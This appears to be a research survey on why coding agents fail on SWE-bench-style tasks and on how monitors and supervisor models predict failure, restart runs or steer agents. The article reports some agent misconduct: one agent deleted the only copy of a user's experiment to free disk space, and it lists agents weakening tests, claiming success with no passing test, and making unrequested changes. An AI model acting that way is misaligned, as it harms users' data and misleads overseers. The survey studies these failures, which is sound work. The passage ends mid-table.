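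Agents using newer models still go through long stretches of searching without making progress on a fix. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,500 SWE-bench Verified runs by agents using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. They defined a search loop as ten or more consecutive searches or file reads without an edit or a test. Such loops appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. Because most runs succeeded, about two thirds of those with a search loop still resolved the task. The loops were twice as common on hard tasks as on easy ones, which may explain part of the difference between failed and successful runs. Strong agents habitually read before editing, so a supervisor who interrupted every long spell of reading would often interrupt good work.

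False beliefs about the code remain a major cause of wrong patches. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, studied 400 runs on SWE-bench Pro by four open models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They extracted the factual claims from each model's reasoning, about 191 per run, and checked them against the original code, the task description and library documentation. Of 188 incorrect patches, they traced 127 to a false claim. In one run, the agent stated that the existing code handled every numbered email field, but it handled only the first two. The agent's workflow was otherwise sound, so a monitor looking for loops or skipped tests would not have flagged the run.

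A false claim is also not enough to show that a run will fail, because 96.7% of the successful runs contained at least one. In the failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 led to a defect in the patch. When the researchers corrected a harmful claim just before submission, the agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, but most of those patches still failed because of other defects or because the tests did not cover the corrected behaviour.

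Forgotten requirements are common when the user reveals the task in stages. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) reports an audit of 287 failed runs of this kind. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misinterpretations or bad assumptions made up about 14%.

Some models also stop too soon. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers 45 benchmarks and many kinds of task besides repair, GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up on difficult problems. On the game-programming tasks of *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after dealing with the issues named in its instructions, and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes found further bugs but declined to repair them. Claude Opus 5 had no dominant type of failure. These failures differ enough between models that supervisors may need to revise their list of warning signs for each new model.

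A run can also do damage and still pass. Rahman and colleagues describe a run that the benchmark scored as solved even though the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent had run out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find.

### Signs of failure and possible help

Most of the signs below also occur in successful runs, so they are only reasons to look more closely. The entries in the last column follow from the nature of each failure, and the studies above tested few of them.

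| Failure | What a supervisor may see | What a supervisor could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A first edit in the file that the error message names, with no check of the code that calls it | The place where the bad value originates |
| False belief about the code or task | A confident claim that no command has checked | The correct fact, or a command that would test the claim |
| Symptom repaired instead of cause | Code that ignores errors, or edits in several files to suppress one effect | The cause, and the part of the program that should change |
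| Missing outside knowledge | Repeated trouble with one external tool; sometimes nothing | The convention or setting that the tool expects |
| Repetitive editing | Changes to the same lines, followed by the same error | A different diagnosis, or a restart without the old one |
| Search loop | Many reads and searches with no edit or test, especially of files the agent has already read | A likely location; on a hard task, more time |
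| Misread output | A claim of success after failing or unchanged output | The line of output that contradicts the claim |
| Weakened test | An edit to a test straight after it fails | The behaviour that the test must keep checking |
| Lost objective or forgotten requirement | Several steps on an error unrelated to the issue, or a requirement with no matching edit | The original goal and the requirements still to meet |
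| Environment trouble | Setup errors that use up steps before any repair begins | A working test command or configuration |
| Stopping too soon | A patch that covers only the examples in the issue | The remaining cases, and permission to fix them |
| Fabricated success | A report of completion with no passing test after the last edit | An independent test run |
| Destructive action | A command that deletes or overwrites files outside the task | A refusal before the command runs, and a safe alternative |

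## Predicting failure and deciding whether to stop, restart or continue

A supervisor can end a run in three ways. The first is to abandon a run that seems to be failing, which saves the remaining tokens but gives up any chance that the agent would have recovered. The second is to restart, which uses those tokens for a new attempt at the same task. The third is to stop a run that has already produced a correct patch, before the agent takes more steps or damages the fix.

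These decisions depend on different information. Abandoning a run makes sense if its chance of success is very low. Restarting makes sense only if a new attempt would have a better chance than the current one, and on a very hard task both chances may be close to zero. To stop on success, the supervisor has to know that the patch is correct.

Most researchers who study the first two decisions train a monitor, a program that reads a run so far and estimates whether it will succeed. These monitors are statistical formulas or language models, so their scores do not measure how well a person would judge the same runs.

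### Telling hard tasks from bad attempts

Researchers usually judge a monitor by its AUC (area under the curve). If every successful run is paired with every failed one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the monitor gives the successful run the better score, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5.

A monitor can reach a high AUC from task difficulty alone, even if it cannot tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two Django tasks that one agent attempted ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a monitor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easier task the same, better score. Of the 100 possible pairs of a success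 and a failure, it ranks 81 correctly because the success is on the easier task, and one incorrectly because the success is on the harder task. The remaining 18 pairs are ties because both attempts are at the same task. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUC is 0.90.

With hundreds of tasks, very few of the pairs in the calculation come from the same task. Same-task pairs made up less than 0.07% of the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues checked. But a supervisor who is considering a restart needs the figure calculated from same-task pairs alone, because the replacement will attempt the same task.

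In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both figures on 147,002 recorded runs from four settings, each pairing a model with agent software. The largest setting, with 67,074 runs on 6,306 tasks, used the model Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands. Repeated attempts at a task mostly ended the same way, and only 1,737 of these tasks had both successes and failures among the runs still going at 20,000 tokens.

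The researchers cut off each run's transcript at fixed token counts and trained a formula to predict the run's outcome. The formula used simple features of the issue, such as its length, and counts from the transcript up to the cutoff, such as files inspected, repeated commands, errors, edits and tests. At 20,000 tokens in the largest setting, the issue features alone gave an AUC of 0.57 across tasks, where 0.5 is chance, and adding the transcript counts raised it to 0.61. Among attempts at the same task, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.50 in all four settings.

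In the largest setting, same-task AUC rose to 0.52 at 30,000 tokens, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000. Only 23% of the runs were still going at 60,000 tokens, so the small improvement came too late for most of them. In the other three settings, same-task AUC was still at chance at 40,000 tokens.

A weak formula could explain these results, so Srinivasan and colleagues tried stronger methods. They trained one formula only on pairs of attempts at the same task, and they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to read the recent messages directly. Both had a same-task AUC of 0.50 at 20,000 tokens. The monitors also did no better on easy tasks than on hard ones. The agents had already run a test in 88% of the active runs in the largest setting and edited code in 33%. Even at the end of a run, the overlap between the agent's edits and the developers' fix separated successes from failures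 with an AUC of only 0.62. This fits the earlier finding that many failed patches change the right files.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found same-task AUCs of about 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run, including for other researchers' published monitors. One of their data sets is the same 67,074 runs, so the two studies are not fully independent. They found that failures were easier to predict later in a run and with weaker agents. In runs by Llama-3 models from 2024, same-task AUC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. In a separate data set covering 17 models, it was 0.83 for the weakest model but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. If this pattern holds, such monitors will become less useful as agents improve.

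Some published scores are also too high because researchers measured them at a fraction of the run's final length, which nobody knows during a live run. One monitor had an AUC of 0.63 a quarter of the way through the run, but 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of text to read.

### What a restart gains and gives up

Srinivasan and colleagues then tested stopping rules by replaying the recorded runs. They took one run, stopped it at 20,000 tokens and replaced it with another recorded attempt at the same task, chosen at random. The original and its replacement shared a fixed token cap. The share of tasks solved under a rule is the average, over all the starting runs, of

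C + S × (G − C)

C is 1 if the original run would have solved the task within the cap and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the rule stops the run and 0 if it lets the run continue. G is the chance that a replacement run solves the task with the remaining tokens. Stopping a run therefore changes the expected number of solved tasks by G − C.

Under a cap of 75,000 tokens, stopping an attempt at 20,000 leaves 55,000 for its replacement. If the replacement needs 50,000 tokens to solve the task, it succeeds, and the two attempts use 70,000 tokens in total. If it needs 60,000, it reaches the cap before finishing and counts as a failure, although it would have succeeded if it had been the first attempt.

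Suppose, as an invented example, that there are four recorded attempts at one task.

| Attempt | Outcome if it continues | Replacements that succeed after a stop at 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds at 40,000 tokens | 0 of 3 |
| B | Succeeds at 65,000 tokens | 1 of 3 (A) |
| C | Fails at 50,000 tokens | 1 of 3 (A) |
| D | Fails at 70,000 tokens | 1 of 3 (A) |

A supervisor who lets every attempt continue solves the task half the time, using 56,250 tokens on average. One who restarts every attempt solves it a quarter of the time and uses 70,000. Attempt B is too long to succeed as a replacement, and every restart discards 20,000 tokens of work. A supervisor who restarts only C and D would solve the task two thirds of the time, but that requires telling bad attempts from good ones on the same task, which the monitors could not do.

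The real replays gave similar results. The learned rule in the table stopped every active run that scored below the median, and the random rule stopped the same share of runs without using the scores.

| Setting (cap of 75,000 tokens) | Solved if all runs continue | Solved with learned restarts | Learned minus random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | −0.5 points |
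| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | +2.0 points |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | +0.8 points |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | −0.7 points |

In two settings, the learned rule beat random stopping even though its same-task scores were no better than guesses. To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues separated the effect of how often each rule stopped runs on each task from the effect of which attempts it stopped within a task. In the SWE-agent setting, the choice of tasks accounted for 1.75 of the 1.98 points. The learned rule mostly stopped runs on hard tasks, where few would have succeeded anyway. The random rule also stopped runs on easy tasks, so it stopped more runs that would have succeeded. In the Qwen3-Coder and MiniMax settings, the learned rule lost more than it gained by avoiding easy tasks, because replacement runs on those tasks often succeed.

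Letting every run continue loses no successes. The researchers tested both rules with seven stopping thresholds and four caps in each setting, for a total of 224 combinations. In 216 of them, continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens. Seven were exact ties at the smallest cap, where the rules had little effect. The remaining combination gained 0.003 percentage points but used 376 more tokens per task.

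The shared cap explains much of this result. Without a cap, a random replacement has the same average chance of success as the run it replaces, so a cold restart (one that keeps nothing from the old run) mainly wastes the tokens already spent. The cost comparison is also less certain than the solve-rate comparison, because Srinivasan and colleagues counted each token of transcript once, although the model rereads the history at every step. If all steps are the same size, two runs of 20,000 and 55,000 tokens involve about 40% less reading than one of 75,000. Restarting may therefore compare better on an actual bill than it did in the replay.

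### How good an alarm has to be

A monitor can predict failure accurately and still do harm. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, give a formula for the change in success rate when an alarm leads to a cold restart:

(1 − q) × t × p − q × f × (1 − p)

Here q is the chance that the current run will succeed, and p is the chance that a new one will succeed with the remaining budget. The alarm goes off in a share t of the runs that would fail and a share f of those that would succeed. The formula adds the failures that a restart turns into successes and subtracts the successes that it turns into failures.

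Suppose that half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and that a failure alarm flags 90% of the runs that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed. Restarting every flagged run raises the overall success rate by 35 percentage points if a new run has an 80% chance of succeeding, leaves it unchanged if the chance is 10%, and lowers it by 5 points if the new run has no chance.

Jain and Vedam also tested a restart rule on seven SymPy tasks, with five recorded attempts per task by each of two models. Each attempt had up to 30 model calls, and the rule restarted any run that had not produced a passing patch after 16. With GPT-5.6 Luna, which usually finished early, the rule raised the success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%. That gain came from a single failed attempt at one task and disappeared when the researchers added 12 more tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, which often needed more than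 16 calls, the rule cut the success rate from 68.6% to 26.3%. A call limit that suits one model can therefore greatly reduce another's success rate.

Abandoning a run can still be worthwhile if other tasks can use the tokens. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed a queue of 250 tasks that shared one token budget to find how accurate a monitor would have to be after five turns. Abandoning runs increased the number of tasks solved only when the monitor's same-task AUC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. The monitors they tested had much lower AUCs.

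Estimates of task difficulty were much more useful. The 250 tasks were half of a set of 500, and the researchers also replayed a second model's runs on the full set. With a limit of 2 million tokens, a rule that favoured tasks with a high expected success rate per token solved 162 of the 500, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. The rule used the other model's results on the same tasks as a starting point, along with the tasks' average token use, so a team facing new bugs would probably gain less. It also helps only developers who can choose among tasks, not those who need a particular bug fixed.

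Restarting can help when a run's chance of success is known to have dropped sharply. Shen and colleagues estimated an agent's chance of success by continuing the same run many times, then used those estimates to choose restart points. They restarted 30 failed runs at the point where a new attempt with the remaining steps had an estimated chance of success at least 10 percentage points higher than continuing. Of 240 real restarts, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. The restart came after seven steps on average, so the new attempt still had most of the steps available.

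A supervisor could not run so many continuations during normal work. The method also worked only on tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which were 21 of the 150 sampled. Shen and colleagues also calculated the effect of an approach that takes less computation, restarting at the step that a language model had marked as the first mistake. This lowered expected success by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with not intervening. One reason is that the newest models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

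### Keeping the edits from the old run

A restart can keep some of the agent's work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a system that clears the agent's history but saves its edits. Its monitor, FailFast, is a small language model that reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it to predict the run's final outcome and how many of the failing tests the current patch would fix. A run can last up to 100 steps, and FailFast raises no alarm in the first 20. The user sets how many false alarms to accept.

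At a false-alarm rate of 5%, FailFast stops about one in twenty of the runs that would have succeeded. Abandoning the runs it flagged saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of all tokens, depending on which of four models the agent used. The largest saving, 20.4%, was with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. But FailFast stopped 67 of 500 runs by that model, and 16 of those 67 would have succeeded, so abandoning them would lower the resolve rate by about 3 percentage points.

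The second part, RestartSmart, gives the agent a new run with a full budget. The code starts in its original state, and the old edits are available as a patch that the agent can inspect, apply or remove. The instructions warn that the edits may be wrong and tell the agent to reproduce the bug first. For these experiments, the researchers accepted more false alarms, at a target rate of 25%, so that the monitor would catch more failures. It stopped 194 of the 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, and both kinds of restart used the same alarms.

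| | Cold restart | Restart with saved edits |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs rescued (of 114) | 23 | 33 |
| Successful runs lost (of 80) | 22 | 7 |
| Resolve rate (66.6% without restarts) | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

Saved edits make the largest difference when the stop was a false alarm. A cold restart's chance of success depends on the task and the budget, not on how well the old run was going. With saved edits, a run that was about to succeed leaves behind a good or nearly good patch, which the new run can check and submit. In the formula from Srinivasan and colleagues, G is then highest when C is 1, so a mistaken stop does less harm. The new run also repeats less of the search and does not inherit the reasoning that may have misled the old one.

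After an alarm, the system lets the agent make its next edit, then waits until five steps have passed without another edit before saving the edits. When Wang and colleagues cut runs off immediately instead, the restarts lost 15 of the 80 successful runs rather than 7, because some of the saved patches were half-finished.

These results do not contradict the replays by Srinivasan and colleagues, because in those replays the original and replacement runs shared one budget and no edits were kept. RestartSmart used 43.8% more tokens than letting every run finish, and the researchers did not test other uses of those tokens, such as a second independent attempt on some tasks. RestartSmart's advantage over a cold restart was clear for Qwen3.6-27B but could be due to chance for each of the other two models tested.

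The experiment also does not show that FailFast can tell failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. When the researchers hid the recent steps from the monitor, it still caught 44.9% of failing runs at a false-alarm rate of 15%, compared with 58.1% when the steps were included. Much of its skill probably comes from recognising hard tasks and long runs. This matters less if a restart keeps the edits, because a mistaken stop then does less harm.

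An agent probably also needs to be free to reject the old edits. Jain and Vedam tested a restart that cleared the conversation but left the changed files in place. The agent succeeded in none of 20 runs, compared with one of 20 without the restart, and the average cost was 57% higher. The four tasks were very hard for this agent, so there may have been little worth saving.

### Stopping a run that has already succeeded

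Successful runs also waste steps. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) ran agents with five models, mostly in OpenHands, saved the patch after every step, and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. Among runs that produced a correct patch at any point, the agent's first source code edit was already correct in 38% to 82%, depending on the model and benchmark.

The agents kept working after they had a correct patch. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs by Qwen3-Coder-30B had a correct patch at a median of step 30 and continued for another 16 steps, about 35% of the run. Laguna-XS.2 continued for 57 steps (60% of the run). Claude Haiku 5.5 had a correct patch by step 9 and continued for 10 more steps (about 54%), while GPT-6 Luna continued for 6 steps (36%).

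These percentages are the most that stopping on success could save, and they apply only to runs that succeed. Qwen3-Coder-30B and Laguna-XS.2 solved between 22% and 56% of their tasks. The saving in tokens could be larger than the saving in steps, because the history is longest at the end of a run.

A live supervisor could not avoid all of the extra steps, because the hidden tests are not available during a run. Agents spent about half to two thirds of these steps running tests and making other checks, which is reasonable when they do not know that the patch is right. Some of this checking may also have value that the benchmark does not measure, since a patch can pass the hidden tests and still be wrong. In the calendar example, a rule that stopped the run when the visible tests passed, at step 5, would have submitted a faulty patch.

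Letting an agent continue also carries the risk that it will break a correct patch. Cim and colleagues found that between 1% and 8% of runs that reached a correct patch later broke it and submitted an incorrect one. More often, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it. Laguna-XS.2 did this in 31% of its runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in nine programming languages, while 8% ended with the patch still broken. A supervisor who sees a working fix break should therefore usually give the agent some time to repair it.

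*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem by examining 914 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 97 of them, the agent had written something close to the developers' fix and later overwrote or damaged it. Five of those earlier patches were identical to the fix, and all five passed the full tests when the researchers resubmitted them. Longer runs were no more likely to lose a nearly correct patch, so a step limit would be a poor way to prevent this.

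Kim and colleagues propose freezing a patch once it passes the project's existing tests. They identified the five recovered patches by comparing them with the developers' fix, so they have not yet shown how well the rule would select correct patches during a live run. In the calendar example, the rule would freeze the wrong patch. A supervisor can avoid this risk by saving a copy of the code and its test results after each edit and letting the agent continue. If a later edit breaks the fix, the supervisor can restore the earlier version.

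### When the supervisor is a person

None of these experiments tested a developer who knows the codebase and decides whether to end a live run. That developer may know things the prefix doesn't contain, such as how monthly appointments should behave in the calendar example.

A developer who restarts can also add the missing fact to the new prompt. Restarting the calendar run without it might well lead to the same mistake. But the fact might work equally well as advice in the current run, so restarting is probably better only when the agent has received the correct information and keeps returning to its old theory. Saving the edits before restarting takes almost no effort.

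There is very little direct evidence on how well people recognise failing runs. Shen and colleagues asked one person with a software engineering background to read finished runs without knowing whether they had succeeded. This reader marked a mistake in 1 of 10 successful runs, compared with 8 of 10 for the newest models, but found no mistake in 7 of 30 failed runs. The reader had the whole log of each run, not just the first part.

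## Supervisors that review a run at intervals

A supervisor can try to correct a run while it continues, instead of stopping or restarting it. In the most common design, a second model reads the run so far every few steps, looks for known kinds of fault, and adds brief advice to the history that the agent reads. All the supervisors in this section are models. The only result directly about people is Meta's measurement of how often its engineers had to step in when a model was also supervising the agent.

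### The review loop

```
history = [issue]
past_advice = []
step = 0

while agent has not submitted and budget remains:
    step = step + 1
    history.append(agent.next_step(history))

    if step % k == 0:
        status, advice = supervisor.review(history, fault_list, past_advice)
        if status != "on track":
            history.append(advice)
            past_advice.append(advice)
```

Here `k` is the interval between reviews. The agent reads the advice as one more message and can ignore it. Some systems leave out the last check and add a comment at every review, even when the run looks sound.

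A long interval gives a mistake more time to do harm. With `k` set to 5, the next review comes an average of two steps after a mistake, and with `k` set to 25 it comes an average of 12 steps after. Shen and colleagues found a median of six steps between the decisive step and the point of no return, so a review every five steps would have fallen inside that window in at least half of their runs.

Shorter intervals cost more. A supervisor that rereads the whole history every `k` steps reads roughly 1/`k` as many tokens as the agent. In a run of 50 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, the agent reads about 2.5 million tokens, and reviewing every five steps adds about 550,000. The supervisor is often the more expensive model, so the cost can rise by a larger percentage than the token count. Some systems therefore show the supervisor only the steps since the last review.

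The developer must also decide whether the agent waits for the review. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that never makes the agent wait. The supervisor works in the background, and after each action the software checks whether a review has finished. Users lose no time, but the advice refers to an earlier state of the run, and the delay varies with the speed of both models. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) made the agent wait when comparing intervals, so that each piece of advice arrived at a known step.

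In the calendar example, a supervisor with an interval of 5 would first look at the run after the tests had passed, one step before the agent submitted its patch. A blocking review could still stop the mistake, but a background review would probably finish too late.

### A list of faults in the prompt

The supervisor also needs to know what to look for. SWE-PRM, which Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues introduced in *When Agents Go Astray* (2025), gives it a list of 12 faults in three groups:

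- **Specification:** breaking the task's constraints, acting outside the assigned role, repeating completed steps, and carrying on after the task is complete.
- **Reasoning:** misunderstanding the problem, choosing the wrong tool, inventing facts or output, and missing or misreading information.
- **Coordination:** drifting away from the task, pursuing side goals, forgetting earlier findings, and failing to check the work.

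For each fault, the supervisor answers yes or no. If it answers yes, it quotes evidence from the run and writes an instruction for recovery. It then rates the whole run as on track, in need of correction, or in need of critical intervention, and adds general guidance.

Most of these faults concern how the agent goes about its work, and a supervisor can spot many of them without understanding the bug. The calendar error is an exception, since it would have to count as a misunderstanding of the problem or a failure to check.

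*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie et al., 2026) used the SWE-PRM prompt unchanged, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the supervisor. On SWE-bench Verified, the resolve rate rose from 8.8% to 40.6% for an agent using Qwen3-32B and from 20.0% to 48.0% for one using Qwen3-Next-80B.

In many of these runs, however, the supervisor wrote part of the fix. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks with a review every five steps, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its patch directly from the advice. In one Django run, Opus wrote out the corrected function and the agent reproduced it. Copying also went wrong on a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, where Opus mentioned two possible designs without choosing between them. The agent picked the wrong one and wrote 46 lines around a class that the developers' fix does not contain.

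Gandhi and colleagues then wrote a stricter prompt that barred the supervisor from giving code or specific technical suggestions. Substantial copying fell to one case in 50. The resolve rates also fell, to 26.8% and 38.2%, but around 60% of the gain remained. The researchers did not compare either version with giving the whole task to Opus, an option that developers who can afford its advice might prefer.

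### Training a smaller supervisor

Supervision by Opus under the stricter prompt raised the average cost of a Qwen3-32B run from $0.05 to $0.27. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained two small supervisor models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which they call critics.

In the first stage, agents worked on 500 training tasks while Opus commented every five steps, and the small models learned to reproduce the comments. They learned to recognise faults better than they learned to give advice. In a sample of 132 comments, 67% of Opus's were correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small model's. Another 53% of the small model's comments pointed in the right direction but were too vague.

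The second stage, which only the 4B model went through, aimed to improve the critic's advice. The critic wrote ten comments at each review point, and a judge model picked the best and worst based on correctness and clarity. Further training then made the critic more likely to write comments like the best one.

The table gives the best result for each agent on SWE-bench Verified. A run counts as submitted if the agent handed in its work within the 150-step limit.

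| Agent's model | Resolved alone | Resolved with critic | Submitted alone | Submitted with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 14.4% | 74.8% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 26.2% | 92.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 14.8% | 58.4% | 99.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 37.6% | 36.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 34.8% | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 29.4% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

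Each supervised run began with the same first 5 or 10 steps as the unsupervised run, so luck could not separate the two before the first review. All six gains are statistically significant, but they slightly overstate the benefit of supervision because they are based on the best scores from trials of several critics and two review intervals.

The largest gain, for GLM-4.7-Flash, came mostly from getting the agent to finish. Alone, the agent submitted 36% of its runs, and about 60% of those were correct. With the critic, it submitted 83%, and about 45% of those were correct. Once an agent passes step 100, the software gives the critic the number of steps remaining and an instruction to favour submission. An untrained 4B critic with the same instruction achieved about half the gain.

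GPT-OSS-120B is a better test of the advice itself, since it already submitted nearly every run. The untrained critic lowered its resolve rate from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the trained one raised it to 34.8%. When the untrained 8B critic flagged anything, it almost always reported a failure to check the work and told the agent to run a test, whatever the actual problem was.

In one Django run, an agent kept using a text-replacement command that inserted the same method several times. The trained critic pointed out the repetition and the unsuitable tool, and told the agent to rewrite the file another way. The agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later.

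A small critic can also reduce the total cost of a run. With the 8B critic, Qwen3-Next-80B needed fewer steps, and the average cost per task, including the critic, fell from $0.08 to $0.03. But all six agents were weak by current standards. With a model that already resolves 95% of these tasks, a supervisor has few failures to prevent and could disrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

### How often to review

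Wang, Ye and colleagues tested different review intervals on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, with GPT-5-mini as the agent and the stronger GPT-5.2 as the supervisor. Working alone, the agent solved 145 tasks and failed 155. The researchers then repeated all the tasks with the supervisor reviewing each run every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps.

Frequent reviews helped most on tasks the agent had previously failed. It solved 24% of them with a review every 3 steps and 14% with a review every 15. On tasks it had already solved, it succeeded at least 88% of the time whatever the interval. Reviewing every 3 steps used nearly 50% more tokens than reviewing every 15. Some outcomes would have changed on a second attempt even without a supervisor, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why the agent solved more of the previously failed tasks when reviews were more frequent.

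The best interval also depends on the agent. The researchers repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the agent frameworks mini-swe-agent, which offers only shell commands, and Moatless, which offers 11 specialised tools.

| Reviews | mini-swe-agent | Moatless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 24.0% |
| Every 3 steps | 33.3% | 33.0% |
| Every 5 steps | 34.0% | 30.7% |
| Every 7 steps | 26.3% | 31.0% |

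Cadence, the researchers' own system, varies the interval during the run. The interval starts at five steps and grows by two after each review that finds no serious fault, up to a maximum of 20. After a serious fault, it returns to five. Cadence can also discard the step the agent is about to take.

Cadence resolved 42.3% of the tasks with mini-swe-agent, but its changing review interval contributed little to that score. A version that reviewed every five steps and could still reject a step resolved 42.0%, but used 17% more tokens than Cadence. With reviews every three steps, the rate was 45.7%, though the difference from Cadence could be due to chance.

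Supervisors that review at intervals get few chances to check a short run. GPT-5-mini usually finished in fewer than 30 steps, and Cadence raised the model's resolve rate by only 4.7 points, compared with 25.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moatless can carry out several actions in one step, and 23 of the failed runs that the researchers examined ended before the first review.

### Successes that turn into failures

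Advice can improve results on average while making many individual runs worse. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) recreated a SWE-PRM-style supervisor that reviewed each run every five steps, and tested it on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The last two columns compare each supervised run with an earlier run by the same agent without a supervisor.

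| Agent's model | Resolved alone | Resolved with reviews | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 35 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 42 | 11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 22 | 17 |

MiniMax-M2.5 was the strongest of the three agents and gained the least, because the reviews cost it almost as many successes as they produced.

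Luck accounts for some of these changes. When the researchers ran each agent twice without a supervisor, the outcomes matched on only 80% to 88% of tasks. On those tasks, the supervised agents gained 4.1, 9.4 and 1.3 percentage points, in the order of the table. The smaller gains are hard to interpret, since dropping the other tasks removes luck but also the borderline cases where advice might help most.

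One DeepSeek-V3 run on Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows how a scheduled review can do harm. At step 5, the supervisor sensibly told the agent to keep looking for the fault. At step 10, the agent opened the exact location of the fault, but the supervisor didn't recognise this and told it to continue exploring, so the agent searched for five more steps. The supervisor suggested a patch after step 15, but by then the agent had decided to stop, and it submitted without a fix.

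Liu, Dehghan and colleagues blame asking one model both to judge the run and to give advice. A model that has to give advice will tend to find something to correct. Their own system calls the adviser only when a fixed rule detects a problem, and it turned just 2, 2 and 7 successes into failures. The stricter prompt in *Steer, Don't Solve* addresses the same risk. It tells the critic to assume the run is on track unless there is clear evidence otherwise, and warns that needless advice makes agents doubt themselves and loop.

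### Would a second attempt have done as well?

Researchers sometimes test a supervisor only on tasks that the agent has already failed. Liu and colleagues, whose study of 150 failed issues appears earlier, did this in their 2025 Expert-Executor experiment. An Executor agent in OpenHands repaired the code, and an Expert agent advised it. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the advice did not come from a stronger model.

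The Executor had to consult the Expert at set moments, such as before implementing a fix, and whenever it was stuck. The Expert also reviewed the history every 25 rounds. Runs were limited to 40 rounds, so each could have at most one such review. The experiment is therefore better evidence about consultation than about periodic review.

The pair solved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to solve with the same model. OpenHands alone, with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 7. In the 24 successes, the Expert most often corrected misread test output (6 cases), patches that hid a symptom (5) and faulty control flow (5).

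Liu and colleagues do not report a plain rerun with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That control is needed because any set of failed tasks will include some that the agent failed only through bad luck.

In a separate experiment, reported in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on every task in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 63.5% of the tasks on a single attempt and 76.2% at least once in five attempts. For another, the figures were 34.4% and 52.9%. Four extra attempts therefore solved about 35% of the tasks that the first agent had failed once, and about 28% of those that the second had.

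Each extra attempt yields fewer new solutions than the one before, so the first must account for at least a quarter of those successes. A single rerun would therefore have solved at least 7% to 9% of the failed tasks, and at most 28% to 35%. For 108 tasks, that is between 8 and 38, a range that includes the Expert-Executor result of 24.

The range comes from other agents, so it does not rule out that the Expert made a difference. Claude 4 Sonnet's low score suggests that many of the tasks were hard, but how much the Expert contributed is unknown.

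Two other features of the experiment favour the Expert. The Expert's prompt contained a list of faults that the researchers had compiled partly from these same 108 failures. They also ran the pair only on failed tasks, so they could not see whether the advice would have made any successful runs fail.

### What Meta found in everyday use

Wink supervised agents that Meta's developers use in the VS Code editor for tasks that include explaining, reviewing and repairing code. Nanda and colleagues first used language models to look for four kinds of fault in about 42,800 runs from a five-week period, and found at least one in 29.2% of them. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16.0% of runs, repeatedly misused tools in 14.0%, made unrequested changes in 6.6%, and got stuck in a loop in 5.2%. The four kinds don't include wrong diagnoses, so the share of runs with something wrong was probably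 higher.

A stronger model did not have fewer faults of every kind. The researchers compared runs by two Anthropic models:

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
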